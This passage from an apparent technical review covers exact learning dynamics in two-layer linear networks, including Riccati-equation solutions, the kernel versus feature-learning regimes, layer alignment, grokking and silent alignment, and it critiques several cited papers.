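$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = g\,(s-u)\,p_i, \qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt} = -g\,(s-u)\,q_i .$$

Each product $p_iq_i = \frac14(\eta_ba_i^2-\eta_ab_i^2)$ therefore stays constant, which confines each neuron to its own hyperbola. All neurons also share the same error, so all the $p_i$ grow in the same proportion and all the $q_i$ shrink in that proportion. A single function $z(t)$, which starts at 1, describes the whole network:

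$$p_i(t) = p_i(0)\sqrt{z(t)}, \qquad q_i(t) = \frac{q_i(0)}{\sqrt{z(t)}} .$$

The equation for $z$ needs only two facts about the starting weights, the average $P$ of $p_i(0)^2$ and the average $Q$ of $q_i(0)^2$. It is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = 2gs\,z - 2\gamma^2hP\,z^2 + 2\gamma^2hQ ,$$

the same kind of Riccati equation as for one neuron. When $P\neq0$, its solution is

$$z(t) = \frac{z_+-z_-\,y(t)}{1-y(t)}, \qquad y(t) = \frac{1-z_+}{1-z_-}\,e^{-2t/t_c}, \qquad z_\pm = \frac{gs\pm 1/t_c}{2\gamma^2hP},$$

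with the time scale

$$\frac{1}{t_c} = \sqrt{\eta_a\eta_b\gamma^2s^2 + 4\gamma^4h^2PQ} .$$

Xu and Ziyin have $4t/t_c$ in the exponent because they use a different loss. Their printed theorem has a sign error in $z_-$, and with its definition of the input scale, $p_iq_i$ would not be constant. The formulas here follow their proof, which has neither problem.

Two neurons with initial weights $(a_1,b_1)=(1,0)$ and $(a_2,b_2)=(0,1)$ each output zero initially. With $s$, $\gamma$ and both learning rates set to 1, $P=Q=\frac14$, so $1/t_c=\sqrt2$ and $z$ rises from 1 to $1+\sqrt2$. The neurons end at about $(1.099, 0.455)$ and $(0.455, 1.099)$, and each supplies half of the target. Their combined output reaches 0.5 at $t\approx0.33$. If the first neuron is trained alone, this takes until $t\approx0.60$.

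Multiplying both learning rates by the same number only changes the speed of training, but changing their ratio also changes the final weights. A single neuron that starts at $(1,0)$ ends at $(1.272, 0.786)$ when the rates are equal. If the output weight learns four times as fast as the input weight, it ends at $(1.099, 0.910)$.

The case $P=0$ needs its own formula. In this case, if $s$ is positive, the weights shrink to the saddle at the origin, like those of a single neuron with $a+b=0$. This is unlikely with many neurons, because one neuron with nonzero $p_i$ is enough for the network to escape the saddle.

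Xu and Ziyin also consider neurons that raise their input to a power $\beta$. The same approach leaves one equation for one unknown function, but they solve it explicitly only in the linear case, $\beta=1$.

### The target and the starting weights set the speed

Under the square root in $1/t_c$, the target appears only in $\eta_a\eta_b\gamma^2s^2$ and the starting weights only in $4\gamma^4h^2PQ$. Xu and Ziyin call these terms the contributions from feature learning and from kernel learning. Their ratio determines how much the tangent kernel changes, as the solution lets us check directly. The output obeys $du/dt = K(s-u)$ with the kernel

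$$K = 2\gamma^2h\left(Pz+\frac Qz\right),$$

which starts at $2\gamma^2h(P+Q)$ and ends at $2/t_c$. Let $R^2$ be the target term divided by the initialization term. If $P=Q$, meaning that the initial output is zero, then

$$\frac{K(\infty)}{K(0)} = \sqrt{1+R^2} .$$

When $R$ is close to zero, the kernel barely changes and the network is in the kernel regime. When $R$ is of order 1 or larger, the network is in the feature-learning regime. In the two-neuron example, $R=1$ and the kernel grows by 41%.

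A wide network with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1 has $P\approx Q\approx\frac12$ when both learning rates are 1. If $\gamma=1/\sqrt h$, then $R=s/\sqrt h$, which approaches 0 as the network gets wider. If $\gamma=1/h$, then $R=s$ at any width. With 10,000 neurons and a target of 2, the kernel grows by 0.02% when $\gamma=1/\sqrt h$ and by 124% when $\gamma=1/h$. Learning is also slower when $\gamma=1/h$, but a learning rate proportional to $h$ makes up for this without changing $R$.

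*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) had already obtained the same expression for infinitely wide linear networks with one hidden layer and whitened data. In that case, the kernel in the direction of the target grows by the factor $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2y^2}$, where $y$ is the size of the target and $\gamma_0$ controls the strength of feature learning. Xu and Ziyin's solution shows how this behavior arises at finite width and without requiring random starting weights.

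Xu and Ziyin prove that large starting weights put a network in the kernel regime only if $P/Q$ also approaches 1. If the weights are very large and $Q=P/4$, for example, the initial output is far above the target, and the kernel shrinks by 20% as training brings the output down, however large the weights are. The ratio approaches 1 in wide networks with independent layers, in networks whose initial output is zero, and in networks where one layer dominates the other.

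The table applies this criterion to standard ways of scaling a network as its width $h$ grows. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, and Xavier and Kaiming are widely used methods for choosing random initial weights. In "lazy training", the width stays fixed while the output factor $\kappa$ grows, and the network's initial output is zero. The table omits constants and uses learning rates that keep the learning time finite.

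| Scaling | Output factor $\gamma$ | Variance of input weights | Variance of output weights | Learning rate | $R^2$ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | $1/\sqrt h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1/h$ | kernel |
| Mean-field | $1/h$ | 1 | 1 | $h$ | 1 | feature learning |
| Xavier | 1 | $1/h$ | $1/h$ | 1 | 1 | feature learning |
| Kaiming | 1 | 1 | $1/h$ | $1/h$ | $1/h^2$ | kernel |
| Lazy training | $\kappa$ | 1 | 1 | $1/\kappa^2$ | $1/\kappa^2$ | kernel |

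If the learning rate did not depend on $h$, the mean-field network would stop learning as it got wider, and the Kaiming network would become unstable. Changing $\gamma$ to $1/h$ and the learning rate to $h$ moves the Kaiming network into the feature-learning regime, so the recipe for the initial weights does not determine the regime by itself.

### Alignment, disalignment and rescaling

Collect the input weights in a vector $a=(a_1,\dots,a_h)$ and the output weights in a vector $b$. The output is

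$$u = \gamma\,\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert\,\zeta ,$$

where $\zeta$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. To change its output, the network has to change the angle or the lengths. Xu and Ziyin call an increase of $\zeta$ learning by alignment, a decrease learning by disalignment, and a change of the lengths learning by rescaling.

Suppose that both layers have the same learning rate and that $s$ is positive. Xu and Ziyin show that $\zeta$ always increases if $z_+>1$ and always decreases if $z_+<1$. Although this condition looks complicated when written in terms of $P$ and $Q$, it depends only on whether the initial output is below or above the target, since $z$ starts at 1 and grows exactly when $u<s$. The layers therefore align if the output starts below the target and disalign if it starts above.

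The lengths of $a$ and $b$ change according to $d\lVert a\rVert^2/dt = d\lVert b\rVert^2/dt = 2\eta\,u(s-u)$, where $\eta$ is the common learning rate. Both lengths grow while the output is between zero and the target, and shrink while it is outside that range.

| Initial output | Cosine $\zeta$ | Lengths of $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below zero | rises from negative to positive | shrink until the output is zero, then grow |
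| From zero up to the target | rises | grow |
| Above the target | falls | shrink |

Layers that start exactly parallel are an exception, because they remain on one line and can learn only by rescaling. Saxe and colleagues assume this starting condition, so their solution for a single mode involves no alignment.

In the two-neuron example, the layers start as the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Training reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees and increases the squared length of each from 1 to 1.41. If the same network starts with $a=(2,1)$ and $b=(1,2)$ instead, its initial output is 4, which is above the required 1. Training then reduces the cosine of the angle from 0.80 to 0.32 and the squared length of each layer from 5 to 3.16. Both networks reach the output 1, but the second, whose layers became less aligned, ends with more than twice the squared length in each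 layer.

For wide networks with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, $R$ also determines the final cosine, which is approximately $R/\sqrt{1+R^2}$. In the kernel regime the layers therefore remain almost perpendicular. Xu and Ziyin suggest that this is one reason why kernel models perform worse. Most of what the hidden layer computes does not affect the output, and the network needs much larger weights than the task requires, which could lead to overfitting. This suggestion cannot be tested in their solvable model, because every successful run ends with the same function on the line that contains the data.

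### Experiments with nonlinear networks

Xu and Ziyin first measured $\zeta$ in networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. They used $\gamma=1/\sqrt h$ for the kernel regime and $\gamma=1/h$ for the feature-learning regime. They trained the linear network to output 2 for the input 1, starting from Gaussian weights of variance 1. For these settings, the solution predicts that the cosine rises from about 0 to 0.02 in the kernel regime and to 0.89 in the feature-learning regime. The simulations followed the theoretical curves. In another test, the layers started almost parallel with a large output, and the cosine fell steadily, as predicted.

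They repeated the experiments with four nonlinear activations, including ReLU and the sigmoid. The networks learned a noisy version of $y=2x$ from 100 random points. The formula does not apply to these networks, but alignment and disalignment occurred in the same situations. Both effects also appeared when the networks learned to classify points from two Gaussian groups, a task with a different loss.

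For deeper networks, Xu and Ziyin replaced the cosine with the norm of the product of two neighboring weight matrices, divided by the product of their norms. They trained a four-layer ReLU network on 2,000 MNIST digits, using all of them at every step because random batches alone can align the layers. With standard Kaiming initialization, alignment between neighboring layers increased during training. When they multiplied the initial weights by a large enough factor, the layers no longer aligned, although every network reached at least 95% accuracy on the training data.

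A test with ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, gives more indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, all versions classified the training images perfectly, but those that started with larger weights had lower test accuracy and ended with larger weights. Xu and Ziyin read the large final weights as a sign of disalignment. However, they recorded only the size of the weights, and larger starting weights may lead to larger final weights for other reasons.

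The scaling theory makes more precise predictions about how much the weights change. In the feature-learning regime, they should change by a fixed proportion of their initial size, whatever the network's width. In the kernel regime, this proportion should fall as $h^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ depends on the scaling. Xu and Ziyin tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ReLU networks with one hidden layer for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). They included a version of the Xavier network that they had moved into the kernel regime by changing $\gamma$ and the learning rate.

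| Kernel-regime network | Predicted $\delta$ | Measured $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Xavier, modified | 1 | 1.08 |
| Kaiming | 2 | 1.93 |

The first two results support the theory, but the Kaiming prediction is doubtful. Gradient descent changes each input weight by an amount proportional to the learning rate, here $1/h$, and to an output weight, typically of size $1/\sqrt h$. The input weights do not shrink with width, so their relative change should fall as $h^{-1.5}$. Expanding the exact solution gives the same exponent. Xu and Ziyin obtain $h^{-2}$ because they neglect the difference between $p_i$ and $q_i$, which is proportional to the output weight. The measured decay exponent of 1.93 therefore agrees with their approximation but not with their exact solution, and remains unexplained.

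The regime also affected accuracy. Moving the Kaiming network into the feature-learning regime raised its test accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and moving the Xavier network into the kernel regime lowered that network's test accuracy by about 10. When the researchers fixed the width at 2,000 neurons and varied the scale of the starting weights, only networks in the feature-learning regime reached 100% training accuracy, and their test accuracy was about 5 points higher.

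### The same solution and the debate about grokking

Nam and colleagues give the same solution for one input, one output, equal learning rates and any starting weights. Their growth factor is the same quantity as $z$, but the exponent in their printed theorem is twice what their equations imply. They summarize the initialization by the weight-to-target ratio, which compares the total squared weights, multiplied by the output factor, with the target. When the initial output is zero, this ratio is $1/R$.

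Nam and colleagues show what happens to individual neurons by starting every weight at $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. About half of the neurons then have a positive product $a_ib_i$, which helps to reach a positive target, and the rest have a negative one. The positive products grow from 1 to $z$, and the negative ones shrink in size from 1 to $1/z$. For 10,000 neurons, a target of 1 and $\gamma=1/h$, the helpful products end at 2.41 and the unhelpful ones at $-0.41$. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt h$, they end at 1.01 and $-0.99$. In the kernel regime, the network therefore fits the target through tiny changes in all its neurons, and the helpful products end only slightly larger in size than the unhelpful ones.

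Nam and colleagues use this picture to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. On their account, the network first fits the training data in the kernel regime and generalizes once it moves into the feature-learning regime, so a lower weight-to-target ratio should remove the delay. They trained a four-layer tanh network on 1,000 MNIST digits and induced grokking by starting with weights five times the standard size. They then lowered the ratio by using a larger target, smaller inputs, smaller starting weights or a smaller output factor, and each change shortened or removed the delay.

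The solvable model does not show grokking, in which the test loss stays high long after the training loss has fallen and then drops. Xu and Ziyin point out that $u$ moves steadily from its initial value to the best value for the training data, so the training and test losses change on the same time scale $t_c$. The test loss either falls throughout, rises throughout, or falls and then rises if $u$ passes the value that is best for new data. The solution identifies a quantity that controls the regime, but explaining grokking requires networks that can fit the training data in more than one way.

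### One neuron with many inputs

The one-neuron solution of Kunin and colleagues complements this one, because it allows whitened inputs in many directions. For balanced weights with a positive output weight and equal learning rates, the cosine $\phi$ of the angle between the vector $w$ of input weights and the target vector, of length $s$, is

$$\phi(t) = \tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\phi(0) + st\right).$$

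This formula does not depend on the size of the weights, so a neuron with very small weights turns towards the target long before its output becomes noticeable. With $s=1$, an initial angle of 60 degrees, an output weight of 0.001 and an input weight vector of length 0.001, the cosine of the angle reaches 0.99 at $t\approx2.1$. The neuron has then learned only about 0.004% of the target, and it does not reach half until $t\approx7.2$. Martin and colleagues call this early phase silent alignment and study it in networks with many neurons and outputs.

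With many inputs, the way the kernel changes depends on which layer has larger weights. Kunin and colleagues call an initialization upstream if the output weight is larger, so that the earlier layer learns faster, and downstream if the input weights are larger. With input weights $w$ and output weight $b$, the tangent kernel for whitened inputs is $b^2I+ww^\top$. In the upstream case, the nearly constant $b^2I$ dominates and the network is in the kernel regime. In the downstream case, $ww^\top$ dominates, and the kernel hardly changes until $w$ changes direction, which delays feature learning. When the weights are balanced, the kernel changes from early in training.

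The upstream case is different in ReLU networks, where a neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary perpendicular to its input weights. If those weights are small, a small change can greatly alter their direction, and therefore which inputs activate the neuron. Kunin and colleagues found that upstream initializations with small overall weights produced rapid feature learning, even though the weights moved little. They trained a wide ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one. The wide network's neurons aligned closely with the narrow network's after an upstream start, but not at all after a downstream start.

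They also tested upstream initializations in more realistic networks. In image classifiers, faster learning in the first layer produced clearer edge detectors there. In a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on modular arithmetic, they made the initial weights of the embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a vector, smaller. The embedding contained less than 6% of the parameters, but this change substantially shortened the time to grokking.

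These results limit what we can conclude about practice from the linear solution. Xu and Ziyin conclude from their phase diagram that the initialization and learning rates of the two layers should be well balanced for feature learning. Kunin and colleagues agree that rapid feature learning requires balance in linear networks, but they find that the right kind of imbalance speeds it up in ReLU networks.

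### How general the earlier solutions were

Xu and Ziyin describe earlier results as particular solutions and their own as a general one. This is incorrect for a single neuron on a line, since Saxe and colleagues solved that case in 2013. Min and colleagues credit both Saxe's group and Tarmoun's group with the explicit solution for a given imbalance.

With two or more neurons, the claim holds up much better. The solution of Saxe and colleagues requires $a$ and $b$ to be parallel. For one input and one output, Fukumizu's balance condition becomes $aa^\top=bb^\top$, which allows only $b=a$ and $b=-a$. Other solutions, including the one Martin and colleagues use, allow an imbalance that is the same in every direction of the hidden layer, so that $aa^\top-bb^\top=\lambda I$ for some number $\lambda$. But the left-hand side has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so with two or more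 neurons $\lambda$ must be zero, and the condition reduces to Fukumizu's. None of these solutions covers the start with $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$.

Earlier work had also studied random starting weights. The 2022 field theory covers them in the limit of infinite width, and for whitened data it gives the time at which the network's output reaches a given size. It also allows inputs in many directions, which Xu and Ziyin's solution does not. Yarotsky and colleagues later derived loss curves averaged over random starts in another large-size limit. Xu and Ziyin added an explicit formula for every weight in a network of any finite width, from any initial weights.

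This solution requires the data to lie on a line. There is then only one mode to learn, so there is no competition between modes for neurons and no selection between features. Feature learning is also restricted. For any two training inputs $r_jn$ and $r_kn$, the kernel is $K(t)\,r_jr_k$, so training can change its size but not its shape. Kunin and colleagues measure feature learning by a kernel distance that ignores size, which would be zero throughout training.

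Training never changes the component of the input weights perpendicular to $n$, so each hidden neuron keeps its initial response to inputs in those directions. The network's output for these inputs can still change, even if they are not in the training data, because training changes the output weights. Xu and Ziyin overlook this when they conclude that the output stays constant.

Exact solutions are much harder to find when the data span several directions, unless the inputs are white. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) cites the view that exact dynamics for general input correlations are broadly out of reach, and instead assumes a special correlation structure that reduces the problem to two variables. Xu and Ziyin suspect that a more general model than theirs may be unsolvable. The mechanisms appear to extend beyond the cases the formula covers.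 In simulations of linear networks with Gaussian inputs in ten dimensions, the layers still aligned or disaligned much as they do when the data lie on a line. The same happened in a linear network with two hidden layers of 300 neurons.

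## Many inputs and outputs: matrix solutions and their assumptions

When the data span several directions, the network must learn several modes, which compete for the same hidden neurons. The imbalance, which is a single number for one mode, becomes a matrix. Theorists have solved the resulting equations for white inputs and certain kinds of starting weights.

### The matrix conservation law

Let $E = \Sigma_{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}$, so that gradient flow reads $dW_1/dt = W_2^\top E$ and $dW_2/dt = EW_1^\top$. Multiplying the first equation by $W_1^\top$ from the right and the second by $W_2^\top$ from the left gives the same matrix:

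$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}W_1^\top = W_2^\top E\,W_1^\top = W_2^\top\frac{dW_2}{dt}.$$

If we add its own transpose to each side, the left side becomes the derivative of $W_1W_1^\top$ and the right side the derivative of $W_2^\top W_2$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_2^\top W_2 - W_1W_1^\top\right) = 0 .$$

This holds for any inputs, white or not. The conserved matrix has one row and one column per hidden neuron. Each diagonal entry is the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's output weights and its input weights. These entries stay constant because we can rescale each neuron separately without changing the network's function. The off-diagonal entries stay constant because we can also mix neurons without changing it.

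With several modes, conservation alone does not reduce the problem to one equation. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs has eight weights, but the conserved matrix gives only three constraints on them. Each solution below needs a further assumption to make the remaining coupled equations solvable.

### Starting weights aligned with the data

Saxe and colleagues remove the coupling by their choice of starting weights. Let $U$ and $V$ be the matrices whose columns are the output directions $u_\alpha$ and the input directions $v_\alpha$ of the modes. The starting weights are

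$$W_1(0) = R\,D_1V^\top, \qquad W_2(0) = U D_2R^\top,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal and $R$ is any orthogonal matrix. The columns of $R$ are the hidden-layer directions of the modes. The conserved matrix is $R(D_2^2-D_1^2)R^\top$, so each mode can have a different imbalance. Applying the scalar solution to each mode then gives every weight at every time.

Saxe and colleagues' simulations from small random weights used 32 orthogonal input patterns, one per item. The items were the leaves of a five-level binary tree, and each had 1,000 features. A random process passed the feature values down the tree and flipped them with probability 0.1 along the way, so items on nearby branches had similar features. The networks had 32 hidden neurons, and the predicted curves started from a strength of $10^{-6}$.

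The researchers plotted seven of the modes, from the strongest to the 31st, for a linear network, a tanh network and the formula. For the tanh network, they measured each mode's strength from the correlation between the network's inputs and outputs. Both networks' curves were close to the predicted ones. In 100 runs with different random weights, the researchers also measured how much later than predicted each mode reached half its strength. They attributed the delay to competition between modes and, in the tanh network, also to the activation function.

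### The matrix Riccati equation

Fukumizu's solution needs balanced weights but not weights that match the data. It follows products of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Stack the two layers into one matrix $Q$ and multiply it by its transpose:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} W_1^\top \\ W_2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = QQ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} W_1^\top W_1 & W_1^\top W_2^\top \\ W_2W_1 & W_2W_2^\top\end{pmatrix}.$$

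The lower left block of $X$ is the network's function, and the two diagonal blocks determine its tangent kernel. Rotating the hidden layer leaves $X$ unchanged, so a formula for $X$ gives the function and the kernel exactly but the weights only up to such a rotation.

Suppose that the inputs are white and the weights balanced, $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$. The conservation law keeps them balanced. Since $Q^\top Q = W_1W_1^\top + W_2^\top W_2$, each of the two terms is half of $Q^\top Q$, and the equations for both layers combine into

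$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = FQ - \tfrac12\,QQ^\top Q, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \Sigma_{yx}^\top \\ \Sigma_{yx} & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

It follows that

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = FX + XF - X^2 .$$

The right-hand side contains only $X$ and the data, so the equation is closed. It is a matrix Riccati equation, and we can solve it by writing $X$ as a quotient. Let $X = NM^{-1}$, where $N$ and $M$ obey

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = FN, \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = N - FM, \qquad N(0) = X(0), \quad M(0) = I .$$

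Differentiating $NM^{-1}$ gives back the Riccati equation. The new equations are linear. The first has the solution $N = e^{Ft}X(0)$, and inserting it into the second gives $M$. The result is

$$X(t) = e^{Ft}Q_0\left[I + Q_0^\top\left(\int_0^t e^{2F\tau}d\tau\right)Q_0\right]^{-1}Q_0^\top e^{Ft},$$

where $Q_0$ holds the starting weights. The matrix in square brackets has only $h$ rows and columns, and it always has an inverse because it is the identity plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

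Each mode gives $F$ the eigenvalues $s_\alpha$ and $-s_\alpha$, with eigenvectors proportional to $(v_\alpha, u_\alpha)$ and $(v_\alpha, -u_\alpha)$. These correspond to the half sum $p$ and half difference $q$ of the scalar solution.

In 2022, Braun, Dominé and colleagues extended Fukumizu's result to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*. They state the original result for equal numbers and a $\Sigma_{yx}$ of full rank, because it expresses the integral through $F^{-1}$, which otherwise does not exist. Their version also contains only decaying exponentials, whereas the formula above divides very large numbers by one another late in training and is then inaccurate on a computer. For 50 networks with random sizes and data, the difference between the predicted and simulated loss shrank as they lowered the learning rate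 from 0.05 to 0.0005.

Braun and colleagues need one more condition to guarantee that the network reaches the minimum. When the input, hidden and output layers have equal widths, the vectors $a_\alpha + b_\alpha$, one for each mode, must be linearly independent. This generalizes the condition $a+b\neq0$ for a single neuron. The condition fails when a balanced network has fully learned a task and must then learn the same task with all signs reversed, because $b_\alpha = -a_\alpha$ for every mode. In this case, the exact solution shrinks to the saddle at the origin. In simulations, rounding errors eventually push the network off this path, but learning is very slow.

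Braun and colleagues also applied the formula to a sequence of tasks, using the final weights from one task as the starting weights for the next. Once a balanced linear network has fully learned a second task, it retains nothing of the first, and its new loss on the first task depends only on how much the two tasks' matrices $\Sigma_{yx}$ differ. Tanh and ReLU networks typically forgot more than linear networks, and the linear formula did not predict how much more.

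*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) solves the matrix Riccati equation exactly with weight decay. If the weights are balanced and the penalty is $\frac\beta2$ times the sum of squared weights, $F$ becomes $F-\beta I$. A mode with $s_\alpha=\beta$ then has eigenvalue zero, and its strength decays as $1/t$ instead of exponentially.

### Two modes, learned one after the other

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and a target with modes of strength 2 and 1. We choose coordinates in which $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the diagonal matrix $S=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$. The starting weights are

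$$W_1(0) = 0.001\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2(0) = W_1(0)^\top .$$

They are balanced but not aligned. The two columns of $W_1$ are the hidden-layer vectors of the two modes, and the angle between them is 53 degrees instead of 90.

The relation $W_2=W_1^\top$ persists during training, so the network's function $M = W_2W_1$ is a symmetric matrix, with $dM/dt = SM+MS-2M^2$. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, study this equation. When $M$ is invertible, its inverse obeys a linear equation, and the solution is

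$$M(t)^{-1} = S^{-1} + e^{-St}\left(M(0)^{-1}-S^{-1}\right)e^{-St}.$$

The table shows the entries of $M$. The diagonal entries are the learned strengths of the two modes. The off-diagonal entry measures how much each mode's input contributes to the other mode's output, and it has to be zero by the end of training.

| Time | Strong mode (target 2) | Weak mode (target 1) | Off-diagonal entry | Loss |
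|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 2.21 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.992 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 2.000 | 0.094 | 0.003 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 2.000 | 0.435 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 0.850 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

The loss stays near 2.5 at first, falls to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, and falls again about three time units later. The strong mode reaches half its strength at $t\approx3.63$ and the weak one at $t\approx7.13$. Around $t=5$, the network is close to the best rank-one function, which is a saddle of the loss. The off-diagonal entry starts at $6\times10^{-7}$, grows to 0.018 just after the network learns the strong mode, and then disappears. Braun and colleagues found such temporary peaks in a similar two-mode network.

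Distinct steps require modes of different strengths and small enough starting weights. For aligned weights, Min and Vidal derive how small the starting weights must be for the network to pass close to each low-rank approximation of the target. Suppose the target has two modes of strengths 2 and 1, both modes start at strength $\varepsilon$ in the network, and close means an error of at most 0.05. Their condition is then $\varepsilon<3\times10^{-5}$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, their theorem guarantees that the network stays close to the rank-one approximation from $t\approx4.55$ to $t\approx5.41$.

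### An imbalance that is the same in every direction

With an arbitrary imbalance $\Delta = W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$, the equation for $X$ contains the extra matrix $Q\Delta Q^\top$, which $X$ does not determine. If $\Delta=\lambda I$, however, this matrix is just $\lambda X$. The equation is then closed again, with

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} -\frac\lambda2 I & \Sigma_{yx}^\top \\ \Sigma_{yx} & \frac\lambda2 I\end{pmatrix},$$

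and the formula for $X(t)$ holds as before. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, work out this case in detail and call such weights $\lambda$-balanced. Martin and colleagues credit the extension to Tarmoun and colleagues as well, though Dominé and colleagues consider that earlier solution numerically unstable. Kunin and colleagues reach a matrix Riccati equation through a different change of variables, also by restricting the imbalance.

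The imbalance controls whether learning is stepwise. The next table gives the times at which aligned modes of strength 2 and 1 reach half their strength. The balanced network starts from strength $10^{-6}$ in each mode, and the others start from an output of zero.

| Imbalance $\lambda$ | Strong mode | Weak mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

With $\lambda=10$ the network learns both modes at the same time, as linear regression does. At the end of training, the eigenvalues of $W_2W_2^\top$ are 10.39 and 10.10, so the two modes have nearly equal strength in the heavy output layer. The eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ are 0.385 and 0.099, so the ratio between the modes is larger in the light input layer than in the target. Dominé and colleagues call this a semi-structured lazy regime, because the tangent kernel barely changes even though one layer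 has learned the structure of the task.

To test whether this structure is useful, they trained networks on a hierarchy of living things and then taught them a new feature of a single item. Networks with zero or positive $\lambda$ extended the feature to related items, but networks with negative $\lambda$, whose input layer has the larger weights, did not. In a trained network with equally many inputs and outputs, small random changes to the weights increase the loss least when $\lambda=0$. In the two-mode example, the increase is about 3.5 times as large for $\lambda=10$ as for $\lambda=0$.

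The sign of $\lambda$ affects the tangent kernel when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. Suppose there are more inputs than outputs, and as many hidden neurons as outputs. If the output layer has much larger weights, the input layer can learn any target almost by itself, and the network stays in the kernel regime. If the input layer has much larger weights, training has the two phases that Kunin and colleagues found for a single neuron: the network first fits the target partially and quickly, then the input weights slowly change direction.

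The solutions make the following assumptions, in addition to white inputs. The last row describes the integral formula as derived here.

| Solution | Widths | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | any | aligned with the modes, any imbalance in each |
| Fukumizu, as Braun and colleagues state it | $d=p\leq h$ | balanced, $W_2W_1$ of full rank |
| Braun and colleagues | $h\geq\min(d,p)$ | balanced, $W_2W_1$ of full rank, independence condition |
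| Dominé and colleagues | $h=\min(d,p)$ | imbalance $\lambda I$ |
| Integral formula | any | imbalance $\lambda I$ |

Dominé and colleagues incorrectly describe their assumptions as strictly weaker than those of earlier work, including Xu and Ziyin's. Xu and Ziyin allow any starting weights when the data lie on a line. Aligned weights with a different imbalance in each mode also fall outside the $\lambda$-balanced class. But with one hidden neuron, the imbalance is a single number, so the formula covers every initialization.

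A nonzero $\lambda$ also restricts the widths. If $\lambda$ is positive, $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top+\lambda I$ has rank $h$, which is possible only if the network has at least as many outputs as hidden neurons. If $\lambda$ is negative, the network needs at least as many inputs as hidden neurons. A network whose hidden layer is wider than both its input and its output can therefore be $\lambda$-balanced only with $\lambda=0$.

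This casts doubt on the claim by Dominé and colleagues that ordinary random weights are nearly $\lambda$-balanced in large networks. Their reason is that each entry of the imbalance matrix approaches the corresponding entry of $\lambda I$ as all widths grow in proportion. One of their examples has 160 inputs, 80 hidden neurons and 120 outputs, and each weight's variance is one over the number of inputs to its layer. The imbalance matrix averages $0.5\,I$, and a typical off-diagonal entry is only about 0.16. But together, the thousands of off-diagonal entries give the eigenvalues a standard deviation of about 1.4 around 0.5. This spread does not shrink when all widths grow in proportion. The matrix approaches a multiple of the identity only if the hidden layer is much narrower than the layers next to it.

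### Silent alignment

If random weights are not $\lambda$-balanced, and certainly not aligned with the data, it may seem surprising that the aligned solution predicted Saxe and colleagues' simulations so well. The explanation lies in the early part of training, when the weights are small and their products negligible. The hidden-layer vectors of each mode then obey

$$\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = s_\alpha b_\alpha, \qquad \frac{db_\alpha}{dt} = s_\alpha a_\alpha ,$$

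so $p_\alpha = \frac12(a_\alpha+b_\alpha)$ grows as $e^{s_\alpha t}$ and the difference between $a_\alpha$ and $b_\alpha$ dies out. The entry of the network's function that links the input of mode $\beta$ to the output of mode $\alpha$ soon grows as $e^{(s_\alpha+s_\beta)t}$. The leak between modes 1 and 2 thus grows more slowly than the strength of mode 1, and their ratio falls as $e^{-(s_1-s_2)t}$.

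The two-mode example shows silent alignment. The strongest singular direction of the network's function starts at 45 degrees to that of the target. The angle falls to 13.5 degrees at $t=1$ and 4.7 degrees at $t=2$, when the loss has fallen only from 2.50 to 2.49.

Martin and colleagues analyze it for networks whose input, hidden and output layers grow in proportion. The output weights start at zero, and the input weights start as a random matrix with perpendicular rows of equal length, multiplied by a small number. These weights are $\lambda$-balanced, so the Riccati solution applies. The theory of large random matrices then gives the singular values of the network's function and the alignment of its singular directions at each time. The hidden layer is narrower than the input. If the two were equally wide, the singular directions would be correct from the start.

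If $2\rho$ is the squared length of each row, alignment takes a time that does not depend on $\rho$ when $\rho$ is small. The network learns a mode of strength $s$ much later, at

$$t \approx \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac1\rho .$$

For example, with $\rho=10^{-6}$ and $t=5$, the network has learned only the modes stronger than about 1.4. With a few modes, the loss falls in steps. In a very large network with a continuous range of strengths, the steps merge into a smooth decline as the threshold moves from strong modes to weak ones. Simulations with 500 inputs and gradient descent with a small step size followed the predicted curves.

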